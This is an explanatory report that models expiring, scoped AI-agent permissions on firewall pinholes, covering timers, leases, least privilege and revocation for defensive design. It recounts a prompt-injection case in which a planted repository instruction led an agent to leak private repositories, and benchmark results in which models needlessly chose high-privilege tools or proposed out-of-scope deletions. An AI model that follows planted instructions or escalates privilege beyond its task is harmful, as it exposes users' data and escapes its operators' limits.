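# Expiring, scoped permissions for AI agents on the model of firewall pinholes, and what happens when an agent can renew its own access

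## Firewall pinholes and the permissions of an AI agent

A firewall pinhole is a narrow exception in a firewall that otherwise blocks traffic from outside. It lets one application's traffic through and, in the usual designs, closes after a time unless something renews it. Permissions for AI agents can work the same way. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, and a task may require it to read one file, once, on a system that holds much else. The operator can leave that access in place permanently, or can refuse access by default and grant only narrow exceptions that expire. How well the second approach works depends largely on what renews an exception. Network devices commonly restart the timer whenever traffic passes, and under the same rule an agent could extend its own access by using it.

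### Firewalls, ports and refusal by default

A firewall inspects the traffic between two networks and permits or denies it according to a set of rules. In a home, the two networks are the internet and the local network of laptops and phones, and the firewall usually runs inside the router. Data travels in packets, small blocks that each carry the sender's and receiver's addresses. An address identifies a machine, and a port, a number from 0 to 65,535 carried in the same packet, identifies one program on that machine. Web servers conventionally use port 443, one of the "well-known" ports (0 to 1023) assigned to registered services. A program that listens on a port can receive data from anyone able to reach it, including people looking for a flaw in it.

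The standard protection against those people is to refuse traffic by default. *Recommended Simple Security Capabilities in Customer Premises Equipment (CPE)* (Woodyatt, 2011) sets out the rule for home routers. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The router forwards traffic into the home only if a machine inside has requested it or the administrator has configured an exception. It discards everything else or rejects it with an error message. The rule has to work without the owner's attention because, as Woodyatt warns, the typical home administrator has no expertise in internet engineering and most devices keep their factory settings.

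Strict refusal would also break much ordinary software. A network game needs packets from outside, and so does a security camera that its owner wants to watch from work. A pinhole lets such packets in without opening the rest of the network. *WANIPv6FirewallControl:1 Service* (Baugher, Saaranen and colleagues, 2010) formally defines a pinhole as an opening in the firewall's packet filter through which unsolicited packets from outside can reach a particular internal address. It belongs to the Universal Plug and Play (UPnP) family of specifications, which let household devices configure one another. ISO (2017), the international standards body, published the specification as a standard of its own and confirmed that edition as current in 2025.

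Baugher and colleagues also use "pinhole" for the openings that most routers create automatically when a device inside the network starts a connection. This kind is much more common, and nobody has to request it.

### How traffic opens a pinhole and keeps it open

Suppose a laptop at home sends a packet from its port 3000 to port 4000 on a distant server. The router has a stateful firewall, which tracks exchanges in progress, and it records the two addresses and the two ports. When the server replies, the firewall finds the matching record and lets the reply in. Each use of this opening restarts an idle timer. If the timer runs out before the opening is used again, the firewall deletes the record, and its default rule blocks the next packet from the server.

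Network address translation (NAT) has much the same effect, although its purpose is to save addresses. In many homes, all the machines share a single public address. The translator rewrites each outgoing packet so that it appears to come from that address and from a port the translator chooses. It stores the pairing, called a mapping, so that it can deliver the replies. Without a mapping, it has no record of which machine should receive an incoming packet. Engineers often call the mapping a pinhole too, although many experts dispute that NAT provides security, as Baugher and colleagues note.

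The firewall needs a timer because it cannot always detect when a conversation has ended. Much traffic uses UDP, a protocol in which programs send packets with no signal at the start or end of a conversation. The firewall cannot distinguish a finished exchange from a pause, so it treats a long enough silence as the end. TCP, the other main protocol, signals the start and end of a connection, but a machine may crash before it sends the closing signal, so TCP records need timers as well.

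*NAT UDP Unicast Requirements* (Audet and Jennings, 2007), published as IETF RFC 4787, requires devices to keep a UDP mapping for at least two minutes without traffic and recommends a default of five minutes or more. For well-known destination ports, a device may use a shorter timer suited to the registered service. The minimum exists because a shorter timer would force applications to send refresh packets too often, not because of attackers.

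Woodyatt adopted both the two-minute minimum and the five-minute default for firewalls that do no translation. When the draft was discussed on the IETF's mailing list, the person who had written the two-minute figure into it said it was copied from RFC 4787 to match behaviour people already knew, and did not object to four minutes. Two hours drew the objection in the same discussion that it "seems a long time to leave your door open".

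For established TCP connections the published recommendation is longer still, at no less than two hours and four minutes. The figure is just over two hours because some machines at either end of a connection send a small packet every two hours by default to keep it going when idle. Traffic sent only to stop an idle timer from running out is called a keepalive. Each keepalive reaches the firewall before its timer runs out, so a TCP connection with default keepalives can carry nothing useful for months and still keep its record in the firewall.

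UDP applications also renew their own openings, and do so more often. *Port Control Protocol (PCP)* (Wing, Cheshire and colleagues, 2013) describes programs that send frequent messages through the translator only to prevent a timeout, which uses bandwidth and drains phone batteries. The idle timer was supposed to measure whether an application needed the opening, but once the application sends keepalives, the timer measures only whether it is still running and still wants the opening.

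#### Which direction of traffic may restart the timer

Audet and Jennings saw that the answer to this question decides who controls the opening. Under RFC 4787, an outgoing packet must restart the timer, because the inside machine needs some way to keep its mapping alive. The manufacturer may choose to let incoming packets restart it too, which helps applications that receive UDP traffic but send none. RFC 4787 warns that this option could let an external attacker or a misbehaving application keep the mapping alive indefinitely and, by doing this on different ports, eventually use up every port on the device. Woodyatt repeats both the rule and the warning.

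The permissive option left a gap that the IETF took nine years to close. Some devices accept incoming packets from any sender once a mapping exists, subject to a separate security policy. Penno, Perreault and colleagues (2016), in *Updates to Network Address Translation (NAT) Behavioral Requirements*, say that a packet the policy rejects should not restart the timer, even if it matches the mapping, since otherwise an attacker could hold the mapping open forever with one packet every two minutes. They also exclude any error message that an inside machine sends in reply to an unwanted packet. Such a message travels outward and would normally count as a refresh, so an outsider could otherwise provoke the inside machine into renewing the opening that the outsider was abusing.

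### How a host asks for a pinhole

The second way to open a pinhole is to request one. A host (any machine on the network) sends the request to the translator or firewall in front of it using the Port Control Protocol, which Wing and colleagues define in RFC 6887.

The host first sends a request specifying a protocol, one of its own ports, a lifetime in seconds, and a random number, the nonce, which it must repeat whenever it renews. The device replies with the lifetime it will allow, which may be shorter or longer than the one requested. Wing and colleagues recommend a minimum of 120 seconds. For the maximum, they suggest the time for which the host's network address remains valid, or half the usual term of such addresses if the remaining time is unknown, or 24 hours. They do not treat these figures as strict, but they recommend a maximum because very long lifetimes tie up ports after the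 host no longer needs them or has left the network.

The host should then send its first renewal request at a random time between 1/2 and 5/8 of the way through the lifetime. If it receives no confirmation, it tries again between 3/4 and 13/16, then between 7/8 and 29/32, and so on, with at least four seconds between attempts. For a one-hour lifetime, the first attempt falls between 30 minutes and 37 minutes 30 seconds, the second between 45 minutes and 48 minutes 45 seconds, and the third at around 53 or 54 minutes. The randomness keeps many hosts from renewing at once, and the early start leaves time to retry if packets are lost.

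This arrangement is a lease, a permission with a stated term that lapses unless its holder renews it. Wing and colleagues compare it to the leases under which home routers hand out network addresses. A client that wants to keep its mapping "must prove that it is still present" by renewing, and if the client crashes or goes away, its mappings expire. Proving presence is a weak requirement, though. A host should renew for as long as it "wishes to have that mapping continue to exist", and the device handles a renewal exactly as it handles a first request. The renewal procedure sets no limit on how many 24-hour terms a client can have.

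UPnP works similarly. In the specification by Baugher and colleagues, a lease can last from one second to 86,400 seconds (one day), and they recommend an hour or more. In their worked example, a host opens a pinhole for 180 seconds, extends it to 3,600 seconds with an update request, and then deletes it. Under the specification, when a router stops allowing inbound pinholes, it also deletes all those that hosts have already opened through UPnP, however much time they have left.

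Under the Port Control Protocol's simpler security model, the device is not allowed to end a mapping before its idle timer would have. Otherwise, an attacker who could impersonate a host might close its mapping, claim the freed port and collect the traffic meant for that host. A host that asks to delete an opening it has just used may therefore have to wait out the remaining idle time.

The agreed lifetime is not always a strict deadline either. Under the state diagram in RFC 6887, if packets are still flowing when the lifetime expires, the opening can continue as an ordinary mapping created by traffic and governed by an idle timer. Wing and colleagues leave this choice to each manufacturer and tell hosts not to rely on it.

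### Who has to approve

Nobody approves an automatic pinhole; an outgoing packet is enough to open it. For requested pinholes, approval is recommended, but manufacturers can leave it out. Baugher and colleagues recommend that the router check the identity and rights of the requester, but they also say that an unidentified host should still be able to open a pinhole to its own address on any port from 1024 upwards, which is all most applications need.

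Wing and colleagues regard a mapping as authorised if the host could have created it just by sending traffic. In a home, the device stays safe as long as it grants on request only what it would have granted to traffic, and for no longer. Authentication becomes necessary where the device is stricter about traffic, as with a corporate firewall that never creates openings automatically, or where it serves several organisations at once. In the ordinary home, then, a pinhole is safe because it is small and short-lived, and anyone's consent contributes very little.

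### Agents, grants and credentials

An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is one request to a tool, such as to read a file or send a message. Software outside the language model carries out the request. A grant is a decision to let the agent perform stated operations on stated resources under stated conditions. The operations and resources are the grant's scope. To use a grant, the agent (or a tool acting for it) presents a credential, which is a token or key. A component called the issuer gives, renews and withdraws grants. Withdrawing a grant before its term ends is called revocation.

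*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to add an optional timeout setting to one source file and support it in a second file, which handles serialisation. The issuer is a monitor called PORTICO, which sits between the agent and its tools and holds a written contract for the task. At the start, the agent can use the first file, one test file and the test command. It asks to read some packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses because nothing in the contract covers them. It then asks for the serialisation file, and PORTICO grants access because a rule in the contract matches the request. The request does not itself read or change the file. It gives the agent two credentials, which Santos-Grueiro calls handles, one for reading the file and one for writing to it. After the agent makes its edit and the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the grant. When the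 agent presents an old handle again, PORTICO rejects it.

In this design, the agent can request any permission, but a request alone authorises nothing. This works only if the agent cannot tamper with the issuer, and many current systems do not ensure that. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the parts of an agent with those of an operating system. It finds that many agents in the style of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source assistant, run the language model, tools, memory and file access in a single trust domain. An operating system separates a program from the code that decides which files the program may open. An agent without that separation may stay within the limits of a grant, but little forces it to.

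Some commercial and open-source systems already have the elements of a pinhole. OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, documents a pattern in which agents start with no permissions and receive narrow grants for each task, with an optional expiry and turn limit. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* calls for a credential that is made for one task and expires with it. These are design documents and do not show how many deployed agents work this way.

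There is little research on closing the pinhole, that is, on ending an agent's permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and state from one task to the next, found that only 72 of the 435 works it covered dealt with authority. It reports many mechanisms for granting and checking permission, but almost none for revoking it while the agent runs or letting it expire. An agent that keeps its state can therefore hold a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually without being detected. An agent that starts afresh with every task avoids this problem by accident, because its permissions disappear when the task ends.

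### What corresponds to what

The comparison between pinholes and agent permissions is this report's own. A search of the web and preprints found no other work that models agent permissions on pinholes, though some may exist. The closest match was *Why AI Agents Need Permission Systems*, a page by the vendor SafeClaw that compares an agent's permission rules to firewall rules, which a device checks from top to bottom until one matches.

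Writers on agents have other names for temporary access. negiadventures' *capability leases ai agents*, a personal blog post, describes leases that a policy service issues for jobs such as a short administrative window during a migration, and that expire automatically. hoop.dev, which sells an access gateway, uses "just-in-time access" in *just in time access for ai agents* to mean a credential that lasts only as long as the operation. All of these are meant to prevent what Santos-Grueiro calls "lingering authority", in which a temporary permission is still usable after the reason for it has gone. The pinhole has an advantage over these terms as a model because its standards specify which events may restart its timer, and why.

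| Part of the pattern | Firewall pinhole | Agent's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The firewall refuses unsolicited traffic | The issuer refuses any tool call that no grant covers |
| Opening | An inside host sends a packet or requests a mapping | The issuer makes a grant, at the start of a task or on request |
| Scope | Protocol, addresses and ports | Operations and resources |
| Proof of entitlement | Matching addresses and ports; a nonce when renewing a requested mapping | A credential |
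| Timer | Idle timer of at least two minutes, or an agreed lifetime, often capped at a day | Idle timer, deadline or a count of uses |
| Refresh | An outgoing packet or a renewal request | Another tool call, or a request for more time |
| Closing | The device deletes the record | The issuer stops honouring the credential, at the end of the term or on revocation |
| Re-authorisation | A new packet or request, usually with no person involved | A new decision by the issuer, under a policy or with a person's approval |

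The rows match less well here because the two arrangements are meant to restrain different parties. A pinhole protects the inside host from strangers. Since the opening also serves that host, Audet and Jennings could reasonably let the host's traffic restart the timer. A grant restrains the agent itself. Santos-Grueiro treats the part of the agent that chooses actions as untrusted, because a hostile instruction hidden in a file or web page may be steering it, and so does not let it reopen a closed grant. To reopen a grant, PORTICO requires a fresh event from a trusted source, such as a new phase of the task or a person's approval.

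## How narrow an agent's permission can be made

A grant restrains an agent only if the issuer can tell which tool calls fall inside it. This is easier for a firewall, because the addresses and ports it matches sit in fixed positions in every packet. Those fields do not show what the packet is for, but firewall rules do not depend on purpose. A grant to an agent usually has a purpose, such as summarising bug reports or repairing a program, and somebody has to translate that purpose into terms the issuer can check.

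### What the issuer can match

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers, the programs that provide the tools. Each call names a tool and supplies arguments. For example, to read an issue (a bug report or request) on GitHub, a code-hosting site, an agent calls `issue_read` with the issue's number and the name of the repository, which holds the project's code and issues. The issuer can extract four things from this call: the tool, the operation (reading), the resource (the repository) and the remaining arguments, such as the issue number.

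In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) define a permission more simply, as an operation paired with a resource. For an issuer that checks individual calls, the tool and its arguments matter too. Two tools may change the same employee record, one through the personnel department's usual checks and the other by writing directly to the database. An email's recipient is an argument, so a grant to send from one mailbox lets an agent write to a colleague or leak information to a stranger. A shell tool runs any command it receives as an argument, so a grant that names only the tool allows nearly anything.

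*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds facts from outside the call, including the chain of people and programs on whose behalf the agent acts and the origin of the information that prompted the request. Two benchmarks show why an issuer might need these facts. In one pair of tests in *SudoBench* (2026), a user asks the agent to complete the action items in a memo, one of which is to send a client's contact list to a consultant. The memo's text is identical in both tests, but a header supplied by the surrounding software differs. The agent should send the list if the header shows that an authenticated colleague wrote the memo, and refuse if it names someone at the client company. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), the deciding fact, such as whether the person whose data is at stake has consented, is in a back-end record. An issuer that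 saw only the four parts of the call would treat both cases in such a pair the same way, but it could distinguish them if trusted software supplied the extra field.

Purpose is harder, because often nobody has written it down in enough detail. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code) that submit actions to a separate language model, the permission checker, for approval. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the request does not mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved.

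Each agent attempted 128 operations tasks of this sort, and the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. Stronger checker models were not consistently better, which makes sense if the checkers mainly lacked the rule, since a stronger model has no more access to a restriction the user never stated.

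The issuer of a permission cannot derive its scope from the agent's goal alone, even when the goal is fully stated, because permission for one way of reaching the goal need not cover another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or disclose them to another party by sending them to a hosted service.

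### Summarising one repository's issues

An ordinary GitHub credential can give an agent far more access than its task requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa consider a coding assistant that uses GitHub's tool server and whose user has logged in with a classic personal access token carrying the `repo` scope. With that token, the agent has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, and it can apply them to any repository open to the user. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs only two of those tools, both read-only, and access to that repository.

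Attackers can exploit permissions that an agent has but doesn't need. In a reported case, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, which users can restrict to chosen repositories and permissions. A token that allowed the agent only to read the public repository would have prevented the leak. It would also have blocked the user's next job if that job was to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

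GitHub offers several easily confused ways to limit an agent's access. An operator can enable individual tools such as `issue_read`, as GitHub (2025) describes. Enabling only `issue_read` removes other tools that would have worked, but the token behind the server is as powerful as before, and the agent can still read issues in every repository. The server also detects the scopes of a classic token at startup and hides any tools the token cannot use, according to GitHub (2026). Hiding them reduces clutter but not access, since calls to those tools would have failed anyway. A fine-grained token gives the agent less access even though the server shows it all the tools, because GitHub's own interface rejects any request outside the token's permissions.

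An issuer can't always pick the narrowest permission that suffices for a task, because sometimes there isn't one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compares permissions by the operations they allow. One permission is at least as narrow as another exactly when every operation it allows is also allowed by the other. Two permissions can each suffice for a task while each allows operations the other doesn't. To read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can hold either `bigquery`, which allows 286 operations across 10 services, including writes, or `cloud-platform.read-only`, which allows 565 operations across 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the operator is more worried about damage or disclosure.

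Xu generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory data, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had no single narrowest grant. For Google the figure was 3.2%. Because the tasks came from the tables, these rates may not match what working agents encounter. Vendors' own privilege ratings are a poor way to choose between grants. For one directory task, Microsoft gives the same rating to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11. Xu suggests showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems right, because the approver is choosing which risk to accept.

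### What agents do with spare authority

A broad grant would matter less if agents used only the part they needed. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test whether they do. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, any one of which can complete it. Three are ordinary tools, and three have more privilege than the task requires, such as administrator rights or the ability to bypass validation. Calls to the ordinary tools can fail with temporary errors unrelated to privilege, and the agent has five turns to retry, switch tools, escalate or stop. The benchmark counts a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

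Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Much of the escalation happened because ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not stop them from choosing more privilege than they needed. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27.0%.

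The tools were simulated and the failures were scripted, so these rates do not predict how often deployed agents overreach. The measure also does not count an agent that escalates after trying all three ordinary tools once. That escalation is needless because every ordinary tool works on the second call, as Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They reran the scenarios on eight models. The largest Qwen model they tested scored 38.4% on the original measure but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 77.2% of scenarios.

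Labelling each tool with its privilege halved the first figure to 19.1% but only reduced the second to 73.0%. Mostly, the model tried lower-privilege tools first and then escalated anyway. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege lowered the second figure to 39.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated under any condition, but without the instruction it completed only about a fifth of the scenarios, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported failure.

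These models are older than the ones Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested, and newer ones may behave better. An issuer doesn't need to know whether they do, because an attempt to escalate fails if the grant covers only the ordinary tools.

### How narrow grants add up to wide access

A grant that is narrow in the issuer's records can still allow wide access in practice, because the agent seldom accesses the resource directly. It usually goes through a tool server, which uses its own credential. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa treat tool servers as potentially hostile because a server can use the full scope of any credential it holds. For example, the issuer may have granted "read issues in repository A" while the server uses a GitHub token that covers all the user's repositories. If a planted instruction makes the agent ask for repository B, GitHub will accept the token, so only a check in the issuer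 or the server can block the request.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take. It is safer to put the narrow scope in the credential, so that the resource enforces it even if the server does not. GitHub advises users of its server to grant minimum scopes and to keep separate tokens for separate projects. Narrow tokens do not restrict credentials that the issuer does not know about, such as a token that a server has kept from earlier work. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's guarantees hold only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer, which they call their most demanding assumption.

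Grants can also be harmless separately and dangerous together, even when each credential matches its grant exactly. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) concerns prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions that the agent then follows. Under the rule, an agent working unsupervised may have at most two of the following properties within a session:

- It can process untrusted input.
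- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

The GitHub attack needed all three properties: a public repository that strangers could write to, access to private repositories, and a way to publish. None of those permissions looks reckless by itself. An email assistant can avoid this combination by reading only mail from trusted senders, having no access to private data, or sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. When a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check.

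To apply the rule, the issuer has to consider the permissions the agent held earlier as well as the one it is requesting now. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose keeping each property attached to the session until the agent's context is discarded, because information in the context outlasts the permission to read it. In their illustrative simulation, an agent acting on a planted instruction reads private code and then loses its read access. The issuer still refuses to let it open a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public repository.

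This version is stricter than Meta's, which would let an agent that has browsed the web move on to internal systems if it can no longer communicate outward. Under permanent labels, the session would already be labeled for untrusted input and external communication, so the issuer would refuse the internal data. The argument about lingering information justifies permanent labels for untrusted text and private data, but it is much weaker for a channel the issuer has since closed.

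Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and does not claim that it prevents ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions. A coding agent that reads only trusted input can satisfy the rule and still delete the wrong database.

### Computing the scope from the task

Companies usually assign employees' permissions by role, because reworking them for every task would take too much effort. But Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents' "tasks arrive as machine-readable text", so software can work out which permissions each task needs.

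Noyan tested this on 600 synthetic tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task has a label listing the minimum it needs from 15 permissions, such as `database_read` and `email_send_external`. Three layers decide which permissions are granted. A role ceiling limits the permissions available to each department, a classifier predicts from the task's text which ones it needs, and a set of prohibitions removes dangerous pairs. Noyan trained the classifier, a small language model called RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan measured exposure by weighting each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent holding all 15 scores 31.

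| What decides the grant | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 84.4% | 23% |

The middle column somewhat overstates the system's performance because it counts permissions that the classifier wrongly withheld, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Still, the classifier granted permissions with an average weight of about 4.9 per task, and only 0.53 of that was unnecessary.

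The denials are the bigger problem, because about one task in five would fail or have to stop and ask for more access. Before the experiments, Noyan had set two conditions for deployment. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied something they needed, and average precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that at least nine in ten grants of a typical permission are correct. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model that Noyan tried as an alternative classifier, denied needed permissions on only 11% of tasks, but it granted unneeded ones on 42%, compared with 23% for RoBERTa-large. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models made both kinds of error when inferring permissions.

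`database_read` alone accounted for 34% of the weight of the unneeded grants. Noyan attributes this to the label, which covers both harmless lookups and sensitive records, and argues that a better classifier would not help. The label specifies a tool and an operation but not the resource or the arguments.

The prohibitions added nothing when the classifier was working. Without it, they cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. They removed permissions because a department could hold a dangerous pair, although 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would not have used both permissions in the pair. Noyan proposes, but has not tested, checking combinations as the agent acts, which would also suit the Rule of Two.

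Whether the reply succeeds depends on how much of the scope the text contains. In Noyan's tasks, the text had to reveal only which kinds of tool the agent needed. In the tasks studied by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, it had to identify whose files, which component and which environment the agent was allowed to act on, and it usually didn't give enough detail. Yang, Zhou and colleagues then added a short statement of scope to each request. On the 132 actions whose rules had been missing, the checkers' wrong approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

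So text can express a narrow scope very well once somebody has written that scope into it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues wrote their statements from the benchmark's answer key, which no issuer has. The system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) instead derives authorisation from the wording of the task and, when the wording is too vague, should block the call and ask the user. Computing scope from text therefore saves the most effort on tasks that people have already described precisely.

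The text also has to be trustworthy. Noyan tested only legitimate tasks and warns that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". The issuer can reduce that risk by computing the scope from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside. But the agent may discover only halfway through the task that it needs another file, as the coding agent in Santos-Grueiro's example did. A scope fixed at the start must therefore either be wide enough to cover such needs or let the agent ask for more.

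## How a permission ends: idle time, deadline, number of uses or completed step

When an agent asks for another file partway through a task, the issuer has to decide whether to allow access and when that access will end. The issuer cannot directly see whether the agent still needs a grant, but it can end the grant based on how long it has gone unused, how long ago it was issued, how many calls the agent has made with it, or whether a record shows the work as complete.

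### Four ending rules

In the formulas below, *t*₀ is the time the issuer makes the grant, *u* is the time of the agent's latest use of it, and *u*ₙ is the time of its *n*th use.

| Rule | What the issuer observes | When the grant closes | Evidence that the need has ended | Where the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle timer of length *I* | Time since the last use | *u* + *I* | Silence | A silent agent may be waiting, and a busy one never triggers the timer |
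| Deadline after *D* | Time since the grant began | *t*₀ + *D* | None, only an estimate made in advance | Tasks finish early or run late, and a fast agent can do a great deal before *D* |
| Limit of *n* uses | Number of calls | *u*ₙ | The agent has made all the calls the issuer expected | Nobody knows the right *n*, and one call can do serious harm |
| Completion | State of the task or step | *c*, when a trusted record shows the work as complete | The record | Something has to recognise completion reliably |

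Suppose an agent receives permission at 10:00 to read one repository's issues. It reads 20 issues, finishes at 10:00:40 and delivers its summary at 10:01. A completion rule would close the grant at 10:01, a five-minute idle timer at 10:05:40, and a one-hour deadline at 11:00. A limit of 30 reads would never close it, because the agent has ten reads left and no reason to use them. Anyone who later took control of the agent could use them, so a use limit also needs an idle timer or deadline.

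An issuer can apply several rules together and close the grant at the earliest of the resulting times.

### The two clocks on a human session

Services that log people out automatically can combine an idle timer with a deadline. *Session Management*, a chapter of SP 800-63B-4 from the US standards agency NIST, describes how. SP 800-63B-4 dates from July 2025 and replaced a 2024 draft of the *Digital Identity Guidelines*.

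An overall timeout ends the session a fixed period after the person logged in. An inactivity timeout ends it after the person has been inactive for a period. Activity restarts only the inactivity timeout, while logging in again restarts both. The session therefore closes at *u* + *I* or *t*₀ + *D*, whichever comes first, where *t*₀ is now the latest login.

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* gives the figures for three levels of confidence in the person's identity. A password is enough for AAL1, AAL2 requires two factors, and AAL3 requires a cryptographic key that nobody can copy off its device.

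| Level | Overall timeout | Inactivity timeout |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | 30 days | Optional |
| AAL2 | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| AAL3 | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

Every level must have an overall timeout, but only the 12-hour figure is mandatory; the others are recommendations. At AAL2, a service may let a person who has only reached the idle timeout resume with just a password or a biometric check, so an idle timeout that comes too early is a minor inconvenience.

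Both timeouts are meant to confirm that the person is still there and has not, for example, "walked away without logging out". NIST has a separate rule for access tokens, which let a program use a service on someone's behalf. A service must not treat a token alone as a sign that the person is present, because the token may stay valid long after they have left. Agents typically use these tokens, so an inactivity timeout designed to detect a person's absence has to measure something else when the user is an agent.

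### What an agent's silence means

An idle agent is often waiting for input. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses a day of production traffic from a coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions. In the median session, the model or its tools were running only 20% of the time. During the idle gaps, the agent was waiting for a person's approval, another agent's result or a new instruction. Most gaps lasted between one and ten minutes, but some lasted overnight.

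The service that handled this traffic kept a processed copy of each conversation for five minutes to save computation, and 59.4% of sessions lost that copy at least once. If an agent needed the same permission throughout a session, a five-minute idle timer on it would probably interrupt a roughly similar share of sessions.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. The median wait for the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten exceeded 20.6 minutes and one in a hundred exceeded 13.9 hours. An idle timer would have to run for at least 13.9 hours to outlast 99% of these waits, which is longer than an entire AAL3 session.

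While the agents were working, the gaps were much shorter. The model took a median of 5.7 seconds to produce its output, and 99% of tool calls finished within 3.6 minutes. A five-minute idle timer would seldom run out during this work, which is when an agent can do damage. It would mostly run out while the agent was doing nothing, which still has some value because it closes access that an abandoned agent or someone with a stolen credential could exploit.

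An idle timer works better if each grant has its own, because a permission the agent has finished with can then lapse while the agent keeps using others. But the median request in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected took only 38 seconds, so even a separate five-minute timer would usually outlast the request.

Activity is also weak evidence that an agent still needs a permission. *RECEIPT* (2026) examines three months of logs from six developers, in which coding agents made 52,953 shell calls. The agents issued 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still alive. Each check would restart an idle timer on the shell permission, even though the agent needed the permission only to find out whether it could continue.

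### How much an agent can do in an hour

A deadline doesn't depend on activity, so neither waiting nor polling changes it. But it limits only time, and the harm an agent can do depends on its actions. A one-hour credential allows 1,800 calls at one call every two seconds. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' logs were slower, making 432,510 tool calls over 2,783 hours of work, or about 155 an hour. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, describes an advertising agent that might respond to one instruction to reallocate a budget by pausing campaigns, changing bids and moving funds through hundreds of calls within seconds.

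In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) measures exposure as the number of calls an agent can make before its credential expires, even if the issuer has already decided to revoke it. An agent that makes *v* calls per second with a credential lasting *T* seconds can make up to *v* × *T* calls. With a one-minute credential, a person making one request per second could make 60 requests, while an agent making 100 per second could make 6,000. Halving the credential's lifetime doesn't reduce the exposure if the agent also becomes twice as fast.

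### Limiting the number of uses

A use limit caps the number of operations an agent can perform, however fast it works. South's case for such a limit starts from the difficulty of revoking access. An agent may hand narrower versions of its credential to sub-agents, and some kinds of token let it do so without contacting the issuer. If the user later withdraws the agent's access, there is no immediate and reliable way to revoke every token further down the chain. Expiry has to limit the damage in the meantime, and South considers time alone "ill-suited for high-velocity agents". A credential that allows a fixed number of operations limits the damage even if the revocation arrives late.

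Permissions that end after a set number of uses are older than language-model agents. *Towards Activity-Centric Access Control for Smart Collaborative Ecosystems* (2021) describes earlier systems that tied each permission to an activity and deactivated it when a usage count reached its limit.

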